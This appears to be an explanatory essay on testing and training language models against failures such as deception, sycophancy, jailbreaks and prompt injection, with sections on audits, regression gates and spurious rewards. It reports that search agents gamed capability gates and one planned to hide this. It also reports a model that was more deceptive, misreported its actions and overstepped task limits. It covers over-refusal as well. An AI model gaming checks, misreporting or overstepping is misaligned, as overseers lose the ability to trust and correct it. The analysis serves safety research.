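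The third suite tests how well a model expresses uncertainty. One of its measures, expected calibration error, groups answers by the model's stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share of answers that are correct. If a model states 90% confidence for 100 answers and gets 60 right, the gap for that group is 30 percentage points. The error is the weighted average of the gaps across all groups. AbstentionBench contains questions that have no answer, and the model should say so. LLM-Uncertainty-Bench and the held-out test on science questions both evaluate the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. The held-out test checks whether the set of answers the model treats as plausible includes the correct one as often as it should.

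### Honesty and accuracy

A model is accurate if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it believes. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked neutrally for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when the user offers a tip for a pleasing answer, is being dishonest. A model that believes the capital is Sydney and tells everyone so is wrong but honest. A model that believes it is Sydney but says "Canberra" to please a user is dishonest, even though its answer happens to be correct.

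A test that only compares answers with the truth cannot distinguish the first two models. It would also give an objective a higher score for teaching the model more facts, even if the model lied just as often. MASK avoids both problems by comparing the model's answers with those it gives when asked neutrally.

That reference creates a different loophole. An objective could raise its honesty score by making the model vague, because a model that states no beliefs cannot contradict them. One of the researchers who proposed methods for the study anticipated this and planned to check that the model's neutral answers stayed definite after training.

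### The winning method for deception

The agents' best deception method trained Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on its own answers. It first collected the model's answers to neutral questions. It then added pressure, such as the offer of a tip, to the same questions and trained the model to give its original answers.

Training only on such examples could teach the model to ignore or contradict whatever the user adds. The method therefore included pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one containing a false statement and the other a true one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Other examples contained harmless instructions about format, which the model had to follow. The set had only about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

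### Was it the objective or the data?

Each method combined an objective with a dataset, and either could have produced the gains. Chen and colleagues tried to separate their effects by repeating the sycophancy search with restrictions. In two of the new runs, the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In a third, they could also use self-distillation, which penalises the model when its next-word probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of itself. If the copy sees only the question and the model also sees the user's opinion, this trains the model to disregard the opinion.

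| What the agents could use | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any data | 4.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, public data only | 6.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and self-distillation, any data | 18.7 |
| Any objective, any data | 26.4 |

Allowing self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself, quadrupled the result, while freedom over the data made no clear difference. The winner of the unrestricted run also used self-distillation, but first pushed the copy's internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, which gave the model a better example to follow.

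The geometric mean exaggerates the contrast. Fine-tuning alone closed about 40% of the gap on the feedback questions but only 1% on ELEPHANT, which lowered its overall score sharply. An ordinary average, calculated from the published figures, would be roughly 13%, 15%, 28% and 36% for the four rows. Each row also comes from a single run. In another experiment on the same failure, Chen and colleagues found that repeat runs of one set-up differed by more than the gaps of six to nine points they were trying to explain. The objective probably matters here, but this experiment does not show how much. It also compared scores only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, without a held-out test.

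### Three roles for the data

Chen and colleagues divided their evidence into three parts:

- **Benchmarks to climb.** The agents saw these scores after every attempt and used them to decide what to try next.
- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents never saw these scores. The researchers used them to pick a finalist from the top three methods on the leaderboard.
- **Petri audits.** The researchers ran these on the finalist and used them for no choice at all.

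The held-out benchmark played no part in the search, so it is a fair test of the method that was already first on the leaderboard. That method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for each of the ten failures. If training had no effect on these benchmarks, ten successes out of ten would happen about once in a thousand tries.

The same held-out benchmark was used to choose the finalist, though. If three methods were equally good, choosing the one that scored highest on 200 questions would inflate its score by about three percentage points. The researchers acknowledge this, and call the benchmark a validation set and Petri the test.

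The held-out benchmarks also differ in how closely they resemble the ones the agents optimised. Each had to test the same kind of failure with different material. For prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in a document or web page, the agents worked on text prompts and the held-out test used an agent with tools. For privacy, the held-out test was a separate part of a benchmark that the agents were optimising. As in the April study, material from one source may allow the same shortcuts, so success on the privacy test is weaker evidence than success on the prompt injection test.

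### Petri audits and larger models

In a Petri audit, a language model called the auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge then grades the conversation. For each failure, Chen and colleagues told the auditor which behaviour to look for and asked it to make up new situations. In the jailbreak audits, for instance, the auditor disguised a harmful request as a role-play or claimed some authority.

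The judge graded each conversation from 1 to 10 on its worst moment, with 10 the most harmful. A jailbreak grade of 1 meant a clear refusal, and 8 or more meant concrete help with something harmful. The audits lasted one, three or five turns. The longer ones tested whether the model kept behaving well under pressure, which a single question cannot test.

The finalists did better than the untrained models on almost every failure at each of the three audit lengths, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. In the three-turn audits, the prompt-injection score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. Gemma-2-2B therefore still behaved quite deceptively after training with a method that had closed 82% of the gap on MASK.

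The researchers also applied each finalist to a larger model. The table gives the gap closed on the benchmarks the agents optimised and the size of the larger model relative to the original.

| Failure | Original model | Gap closed (%) | Larger model | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96 | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82 | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79 | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |
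| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67 | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60 | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57 | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41 | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39 | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26 | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 |

Chen and colleagues report that the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted on the larger models, and that those models' Petri scores were as good as or better than before training. In four cases the larger model also came from a different developer, which makes the test harder. But the held-out benchmark had already helped to choose the finalist, so a method that won because of a quirk in that benchmark could benefit from the same quirk on the larger model. The Petri results don't have this problem. The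 largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system.

The gap-closed figures come from the search itself, so they are selection scores and somewhat too high. The choice of models may inflate them slightly more. For each failure, the researchers picked the model with the most room to improve, and a model can look worse than it is by chance on the baseline test.

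### Do better benchmark scores mean better audits?

If the benchmarks measure something real, methods that score higher on them should also do better in audits. Chen and colleagues checked this for two failures. They ranked the methods that had passed the capability check and scored above zero, picked four from different points in the ranking, and ran 100 three-turn audits on each.

| Method's place in the ranking | Petri score, deception | Petri score, prompt injection |
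|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Benchmark scores and audit results improve together up to the middle of the ranking, but above it the audit results barely change. On deception, the top-ranked method did slightly worse than the middle-ranked one, although the difference is well within the margin of error. The lowest-ranked method had a positive benchmark score but made Gemma more deceptive than it was before training.

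The researchers offer three explanations: the agents may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have been nearly as safe as they could be, or progress may be continuing too slowly to show across four methods. The winner's curse could also contribute. Whatever the reason, the benchmarks were better for identifying bad candidates than for ranking the best ones, as MT-Bench was in the DiscoPOP search.

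Another experiment shows that benchmark scores and audits can even disagree. Chen and colleagues repeated two of the searches, this time having a judge reject any method it did not rate as surprising enough. For sycophancy, the new winner had a higher benchmark score than the old one (34% compared with 23%) but did worse in the audits, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model. For power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, but the new one was far safer in the audits. The team could have found such differences by auditing several leading methods for each failure, but would then have needed another test for the final result.

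### What happens with only one benchmark

In the single-benchmark experiment mentioned earlier, a method did well on the prompt-injection benchmark it was optimised for but failed on two others. The researchers also tested it on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark for prompt injection, where it closed 69.4% of the gap, according to a chart in Chen and colleagues.

The text of the report does not discuss this figure, and concludes that the method was specific to the surface of one benchmark. That is too strong, because the method also worked on InjecAgent, which tests a quite different setting, an agent using tools. But it failed on two benchmarks from Tensor Trust, a game in which players try to hijack a model or extract its secrets. This shows a weakness in relying on one held-out benchmark, since a team that had searched on the first benchmark and checked the winner only on InjecAgent would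 have concluded that it generalised well.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks on a larger scale. Three teams of eight agents each optimised for a different benchmark and scored 453 methods in total. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On the tests a team had not optimised for, the average change in its winner's score was within 0.03 of zero.

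That average covers the other two jailbreak tests and a third test of whether the model still answers harmless questions. A model that refuses more would gain on the first two and lose on the third, so the average could be near zero even if the individual scores changed. Two of the three scores fell for every team, so every team's model must have got worse on at least one of the unseen jailbreak tests. Optimising a single jailbreak benchmark did not reliably protect the model from other jailbreaks.

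These experiments support scoring on several benchmarks, although they don't show how many are enough. The researchers recommend using as many as possible, because they could not predict which single benchmark would lead to methods that generalise. Each added benchmark makes every method take longer to score, but it doesn't require extra training runs, as training separately in several domains would.

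### Thirty ideas from human researchers

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven failures, and the study's team implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds.

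| Failure | Human ideas | Best human idea (%) | Agents' best (%) | Hours until the agents led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 51 | 82 | 9.7 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12 | 26 | 7.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10 | 67 | 14.5 |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 2 | 79 | 2.8 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 0 | 41 | 3.5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 0 | 60 | 6.7 |
| Reward hacking | 5 | 0 | 96 | 0.0 |

The human column includes only ideas that passed the capability check. Without that check, the best ideas would have closed 68% of the gap for deception, 15% for prompt injection and 23% for power seeking.

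The agents outscored the people on all seven failures, taking the lead after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The people never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for most failures. The agents' figure is also the best of many noisy scores. They also note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had more time, resources and motivation to produce strong ideas.

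The agents' lead may owe more to repeated trials than to better ideas. A sensible idea scores zero if it misses on one benchmark, and a person with a single attempt has no chance to fix it. The agents had the same difficulty at first. On social bias, they searched for 6.7 hours before any method scored above zero and passed the capability check. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both worked by training the model to stand by its own neutral answers.

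A chart in Anthropic's summary shows the agents closing 85% of the deception gap and people closing 20%, which makes the difference look larger than it was. The 85% is the average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, including the weak ones.

The study also gave the agents human ideas as starting points. Thirty searches with a human idea ended with scores similar to those of thirty without one. Every search began with a survey of methods that people had published, so this result does not show that human ideas are useless.

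### What the audits and benchmarks can miss

Petri was the only test that the study did not use for selection, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both its auditor and its judge. If that model tends to miss a kind of harm, the auditor is unlikely to stage a scenario that reveals it, and the judge is unlikely to notice it. The auditor was also looking for the behaviour that the benchmarks measure, so it was unlikely to find anything else.

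Comparing trained and untrained models removes a judge's bias only if the bias affects both equally. The winning deception method taught Gemma to open its corrections with a fixed phrase of three to five words. A judge may give credit for a phrase that sounds like a correction even when the rest of the answer misleads. Nobody has tested whether that happened. Using an auditor and a judge from two other developers would help to find out, as would having people read a sample of the conversations.

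A search of this kind cannot work on a failure that has no benchmark. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of something the study did not measure, and notes that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

It is also unknown whether the improvements survive further training, which Chen and colleagues did not test. After correcting a model's behaviour, developers may train it further, for example with reinforcement learning on maths or programming tasks. This may undo a correction that took only half an hour of training on a few thousand examples. A team could check by giving the corrected and original models the same further training and then repeating the audits.

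Finally, each of these searches scored methods on only one kind of failure. A method that made a model less sycophantic could also have made it more willing to reveal private information, and the method's leaderboard rank would not have changed.

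## Regression gates for safety, honesty, sycophancy and capability

A regression gate is a pass/fail rule that rejects any candidate that worsens a measured behaviour, regardless of its main score. Chen and colleagues used one to protect general ability in their August 2026 study. Every trained model answered 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit.

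A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. All ten reported methods passed, even though they all scored lower on IFEval than the untrained models and five lost between 9.5 and 12 points.

### Why a 12-point drop passed

If a model gets a share p of n prompts right, its 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n).

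Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 prompts right before training, with an interval of 74.5% to 85.5%, and 68% right afterwards, with an interval of 61.5% to 74.5%. The two intervals just touch, so the method passes despite a loss of 12 points. For starting scores between about 75% and 85%, the largest permitted drop is 11 to 13 points, the range that Chen and colleagues give.

That limit applies to the measured drop, which includes noise. In the example, the standard error of the difference is 4.3 points. A method with a true drop of 12 points would fail only about half the time, and the true drop would have to be nearly 16 points for the method to fail 80% of the time.

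Flagging a drop only when two separate intervals don't overlap is also more lenient than the usual test, which puts one interval around the difference. In this example, the usual test would have flagged any drop of more than about 8.5 points, which probably includes all five of the large IFEval losses.

The gate also tests each method separately, so it cannot take into account that all ten scores fell. Chance is unlikely to explain this, just as it is unlikely to explain the ten gains on the held-out benchmarks, even though the comparisons were not fully independent (the ten methods used only five base models and the same 200 prompts). Chen and colleagues concede that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In the PDF of their report, they describe the methods as preserving general capability, but the phrase "largely preserving" in the web version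 fits the results better.

A search makes this leniency more harmful. Once a method has passed, only its safety score counts, so the agents gain nothing by keeping the loss of ability well below the limit. With about 150 methods tried for most failures, some that do real damage will also pass by chance on the 200 prompts.

In 63% of their methods, the agents tried to stay within the limit by adding a penalty for drifting from the original model or mixing in ordinary instruction data. Some also tried to cheat. Ten of the 39 methods the monitor flagged trained on data that copied a benchmark's format, and one agent planned to describe its formatting exercises as generic to hide their resemblance to IFEval. The prompts used for a gate therefore need the same protection from the agents as the prompts used for the main score.

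### Who has to prove what

The team subtracts the old objective's score from the candidate's score and calculates an interval around the difference. Under a block-on-harm rule, the team rejects the candidate only if the whole interval lies below zero. Under a non-inferiority rule, the team chooses in advance the largest loss it would tolerate, m, and accepts the candidate only if the whole interval lies above −m.

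Suppose both models score near 50% on 200 prompts and the candidate is 4 points behind. The 95% interval for d runs from about −14 to +6. The block-on-harm rule accepts the candidate because the interval includes zero. A non-inferiority rule with a 3-point margin rejects it because a loss of about 14 points is still plausible. Block-on-harm accepts nearly everything when there are so few prompts, so a team can get more candidates through by testing less. Under non-inferiority, the team has to test more, because the rule rejects nearly everything at this sample size.

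The number of prompts needed for non-inferiority follows from two requirements. A candidate whose true loss is exactly m should have only a 5% chance of passing, so the measured d must exceed −m by 1.645 standard errors. A candidate that is truly as good as the old objective should pass 80% of the time, which takes another 0.84 standard errors. So m must equal about 2.49 standard errors. With scores near 50% and n prompts for each model, the standard error is √(0.5/n), which gives

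n = 0.5 · 2.49² / m² ≈ 3.1 / m².

For a margin of 3 points (m = 0.03), n is about 3,400 prompts per model. If the candidate is truly one point worse than the old objective, a loss the team has said it would accept, the test needs about 7,700 prompts per model to give it an 80% chance of passing. With 200 prompts per model, the smallest margin that meets both requirements is 12.4 points.

Pairing reduces these numbers. If both models answer the same prompts, the prompts that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to d. Only the share q on which the models differ adds noise, so for two equally good models

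n = q · 2.49² / m².

Two unrelated models that each score 50% differ on half the prompts, so the comparison again needs 3,400 prompts. Two models trained from the same base on the same data will usually agree much more often. If they differ on 20% of prompts, about 1,400 prompts are enough, and if they differ on 10%, about 700 are.

Pairing would have helped with IFEval, where Chen and colleagues gave every model the same 200 prompts. Suppose a trained model failed 30 prompts that the untrained model had passed, and passed 10 that the untrained model had failed. Their gate would normally allow this 10-point loss. But if training made no difference, at least 30 of the 40 changed results would be new failures only about once in 900 tries.

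More prompts cannot remove the variation between training runs, though. If the scores of models trained with the same objective have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1 points from seeds alone. With one run of each objective, an equally good objective then has less than an 80% chance of passing with a 3-point margin, however many prompts are used. Four runs of each can raise the chance to 80%, given enough prompts.

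A non-inferiority rule also allows slow decline. If each new objective may be 3 points worse than the last, five replacements in a row can lower the score by 15 points. The team can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the original objective.

### Many gates and many candidates

Suppose a team has ten independent gates, and each wrongly rejects 5% of harmless candidates. The chance that a harmless candidate fails at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Cutting each gate's false rejection rate to 0.5% lowers that chance to about 5%, but harm must then be larger for a gate to detect it. The rule Chen and colleagues used is lenient. When the two intervals are equally wide, it rejects a harmless method on any one test about 0.3% of the time.

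Non-inferiority gates have a similar problem. If each gate passes 80% of candidates that are as good as the baseline, only 11% of them pass all ten gates. For 80% to pass all ten, each gate must pass 97.8%, and testing for a 3-point margin then requires about 7,400 unpaired prompts per model instead of 3,400.

Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a harmful one passes. If each of ten harmful candidates has a 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89). If harm also raises the main score, that candidate may well win the search. Using fresh prompts to retest the candidates that passed would reduce each harmful candidate's chance of passing both tests to 4%, and the chance that any of the ten does so to about a third. Retesting on the old prompts would help much less, because any candidate those prompts happened to suit would pass again.

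### Ten failures in one search

Chen and colleagues also ran three searches in which agents had to reduce ten failures at once, with gates against side effects. The score came from Petri audits, so the audits were no longer an independent test.

In one of them, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint (a version saved partway through training) of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had gone through some supervised training on alignment data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method, so this was not a search for an objective. The researchers rejected any attempt that significantly worsened any of the ten failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

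Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, while the released Opus 4.8 closes 72%. This comparison favours Sonnet 5, because its 65% is the best of many scores on the audit it was optimising. If the audit's noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 50 equally good solutions would score about 4.5 points too high. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only these ten failures and does not directly apply to alignment as a whole.

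The other two searches used the open models GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. For each model, twelve Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for seven days, and every submission went through 548 adversarial conversations. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, concealed uncertainty and help with harmful activities.

A plain geometric mean would have been too strict. The untrained models already did well on most of the ten failures, so at least one would often have shown no improvement, making the whole score zero. The researchers instead took the geometric mean over the failures that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. A method that closes half the gap on one failure and leaves the other nine unchanged scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%.

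A higher score on such an audit does not always mean a safer model, and the researchers added four gates for that reason:

- A model that produces gibberish does no harm, so a program checked for answers that were extremely short or repetitive.
- A model that recognises a test may behave well only during tests, so a judge rated how openly it showed that it knew.
- A large gain on one failure can outweigh a loss on another, so a significant loss on any of the ten meant rejection.
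- A model can avoid harm by refusing everything, so the judge also rated unjustified refusals from 1 (none) to 10 (refusing a plainly harmless request).

The capability tests still applied as well. Nearly all the rejections involved refusals.

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions with a score | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that failed a gate | 73 | 90 |
| Of these, submissions that failed on refusals | 69 | 84 |
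| Best score among those that passed (%) | 21.6 | 38.7 |
| Best score among those that failed (%) | 48.0 | 54.4 |
| Limit for the refusal rating | 1.024 | 1.005 |
| Winner's refusal rating, with 95% interval | 1.047 (1.024 to 1.071) | 1.015 (1.004 to 1.030) |

Without the refusal gate, the GLM search would have picked the submission that scored 48.0. It beat the winner on nine of the ten failures. On sycophancy, for example, it closed 64.5% of the gap, compared with 16.7% for the winner. But its refusal rating was 1.871. The difference from the untrained model's rating is equivalent to about 52 more of the 548 conversations getting the worst possible rating.

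A submission failed this gate only if its whole interval lay above the limit. Both winners had average ratings above the limit but passed because the lower ends of their intervals were at or just below it. One would expect this from a search that gains by refusing more until a gate stops it. Under a non-inferiority rule with a margin of 0.05, the GLM winner would have failed, because the upper end of its interval is 0.06 above the untrained model's rating of 1.011.

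Even so, the winner's increase is small, about two more conversations with the worst rating. A greater concern is that the judge looked for unjustified refusals in adversarial conversations, which probably contain few harmless requests. A separate set of harmless requests would be a more sensitive test. Chen and colleagues used one in their single-benchmark jailbreak searches, where the methods that failed the refusal gate again did much better on the main score. According to the web version, those methods closed 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench, compared with 28.6% for the methods that passed. Some models answered as few as 6% of the harmless prompts, when the gate required 58%.

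The gate that blocks submissions for worsening any of the ten failures rejected only two in the GLM search and none in the Qwen search. Chen and colleagues conclude that fixing one failure did not measurably worsen the others. But 135 of the 340 GLM submissions scored worse than the untrained model on help with harmful activities. Many of those losses were probably noise, which this kind of gate can't distinguish from small real losses.

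### Sycophancy and over-correction

A model can do well on a badly designed safety test by refusing every request, and on a badly designed sycophancy test by disagreeing with everything the user says. For example, if a sycophancy test contains only conversations in which the user wrongly disputes a correct answer, a model that never changes its answer gets full marks, even though it would also reject every valid correction.

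A3 (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) is an automated agent that trains a model against both a bad behaviour and overcorrecting for it. A3 starts from one example of the behaviour, works out what kinds of prompt might cause it, and writes 20 harmful and 20 benign prompts for each kind. For sycophancy, the harmful prompts are conversations in which the user rejects a correct answer. In the benign ones, the user points out a real mistake in the model's first answer, so the model should agree. A3 then fine-tunes the model repeatedly, adjusting the mix of harmful, benign and ordinary training data after each attempt.

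The researchers set separate targets. The model should fail on less than 5% of harmful prompts, lose no more than 1% on capability benchmarks, and make as few mistakes on benign prompts as possible. On kinds of prompt that A3 had kept out of training, Qwen-2.5-7B gave in to the user on 5.3% of harmful prompts, narrowly missing the 5% target. It wrongly held its ground on only 1.1% of benign prompts, which shows that it had not simply become stubborn. On SycophancyEval, which A3 did not write, the sycophancy rate fell from 68% to 42%, a large improvement but much smaller than the one on A3's own prompts.

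The capability results show how hard it is to check a strict limit. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 52.9% to 52.4%, with an error of ±2.5 points on each score. The measured loss is within the 1% target, but the true loss could easily exceed it. Showing that the true loss is below one point would take about 31,000 questions per model in an unpaired comparison.

Such a limit is meant to prevent losses like the one Zhang and colleagues saw with Llama-3.1-8B. When they trained it on a random mix of data with the settings they had used for Qwen, its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%. A3 avoided this drop by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, but then reduced the sycophancy failure rate by only a little over 2%.

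### Gates for a new preference loss

The DiscoPOP search had no gates for safety or honesty. A similar search today could include five, each of which either counts the opposite error as well or is paired with a second gate that does.

| Gate | Test | What counts against the model | Opposite error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy under pushback | The user disputes an answer over several turns | It abandons a correct answer | It defends a wrong answer against a valid correction |
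| Honesty under pressure | The same question, first neutral, then with a reason to lie | It contradicts its neutral answer | It gives no definite answer to the neutral question |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers, each with a stated confidence | Its confidence differs from its accuracy | It states the same confidence for every answer |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | It gives concrete help | It refuses harmless requests (next row) |
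| Refusal of harmless requests | Harmless requests that look like harmful ones | It refuses or gives only part of the help | It complies with harmful requests (previous row) |

A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always claims 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust. Scoring each answer with the squared penalty from *Beyond Binary Rewards* would favour a model that can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Ordinary capability tests should run alongside the five gates, with enough prompts to detect a loss like the one on IFEval.

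The right baseline for a new preference loss is a model trained with DPO on the same preference pairs, from the same base model, with β tuned equally carefully for both objectives. Preference data can make a model more sycophantic under any loss, because raters often favour agreement. If the baseline were the untrained model, this effect of the data would look like an effect of the new loss. But a new loss that is just as harmful as DPO would pass the comparison with DPO, so the model also has to meet a fixed limit, independent of DPO, before anyone uses it.

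The margins should reflect how much harm a failure causes. A team might accept a 3-point loss on sycophancy but only a 1-point loss on harmful compliance. Rare behaviours produce less noise, so testing them at a given margin takes fewer prompts. If both models comply with about 2% of harmful requests, a 1-point margin needs about 2,400 unpaired prompts per model, compared with 31,000 when scores are near 50%.

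Tests this large are practical only for a few finalists. During the search, a few hundred prompts and a block-on-harm rule can remove losses that badly damage the model. The team then applies the non-inferiority rule to the finalists, using new prompts and several training runs. At the speed of the DiscoPOP search, four runs of DPO and four of one finalist would take about four hours in total. The team should write down the margins before it sees any scores, because it may be tempted to widen a margin when a favourite misses it by half a point.

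### The release that OpenAI cancelled

A gate has an effect only if the developer acts on the result. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

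Like the gates above, this was a comparison with an earlier model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the newer model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large the difference was or what rule OpenAI applied.

The previous version had set a high standard for staying within the limits of a task. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A result of zero still leaves some uncertainty, because a model with no failures in 100 cases could have a true failure rate as high as 3% at the 95% confidence level.

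Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Stopping early and overreaching may well be opposite errors, like refusing harmless requests and helping with harmful ones. A test that measured only completed tasks would have favoured the new model. Jain acknowledged that "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

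The decision contrasts with the GPT-4o update of 2025, which OpenAI launched despite its testers' unease. This time the evidence came from evaluations that measured the fault directly. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model. It has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 did badly on would show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

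## Replication on other base models: the spurious-rewards experiments

The score a trained model gets from a gate or an answer key depends on both the training objective and the base model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Spurious Rewards* that the base model's effect can be large. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger version of the model in the POISE search, with rewards that depended on a coin toss, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

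### Five rewards on ten models

The team trained ten models with GRPO, the algorithm that POISE also started from. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, four from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from the OLMo 2 family, whose training data is public. For each model, only the reward changed between runs.

| Reward | What earns a reward of 1 | Gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
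| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | One particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The model started at 49.4%. For the incorrect reward, the researchers kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, then rewarded it for giving that wrong answer.

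Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with each of the four non-random rewards. On the Llama and OLMo models, random and incorrect rewards almost never helped, and accuracy sometimes fell. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues also retested two published training methods. One rewards a model for agreeing with its own most common answer, and the other trains on a single problem. Both worked on the Qwen models but often gave no gain on the other families, so a researcher who had tested only Qwen models would have called both a success.

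### Why random rewards helped Qwen

Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code in its answers. Before this training, the model wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the answers without code. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%.

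Forcing Qwen2.5-Math-7B to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Code explains only part of the gain from spurious rewards. When the researchers stopped rewarding answers that contained code, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the reward for incorrect answers raised its MATH-500 score as much as before.

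The advantages that GRPO calculates from random rewards average zero, so it is less obvious why these rewards should strengthen any habit. The researchers point to clipping, a rule that limits how far GRPO can change a token's probability in one round. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once a probability has moved further than that, rewards that would push it further have no effect, but those that would bring it back still do. Random rewards therefore tend to raise a probability that has fallen by more than 20% and lower one that has risen by more than 20%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. It cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1, so only the upward push applies to it, and the model's strongest habits grow stronger. With clipping switched off, random rewards gave no reliable gain, although some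 runs still improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation. They calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to improve the model directly, and they report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. In their account, random rewards do less damage to an accurate model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random. Shao and colleagues still give clipping as the cause in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

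### Had Qwen seen the test problems?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised MATH-500, so they showed each model the first 60% of every problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, Qwen completed none and answered 2% correctly. With the same check, they also found leaks in AMC (42%) and AIME 2024 (20%), two of the tests that POISE used to score a smaller Qwen model, but none in AIME 2025.

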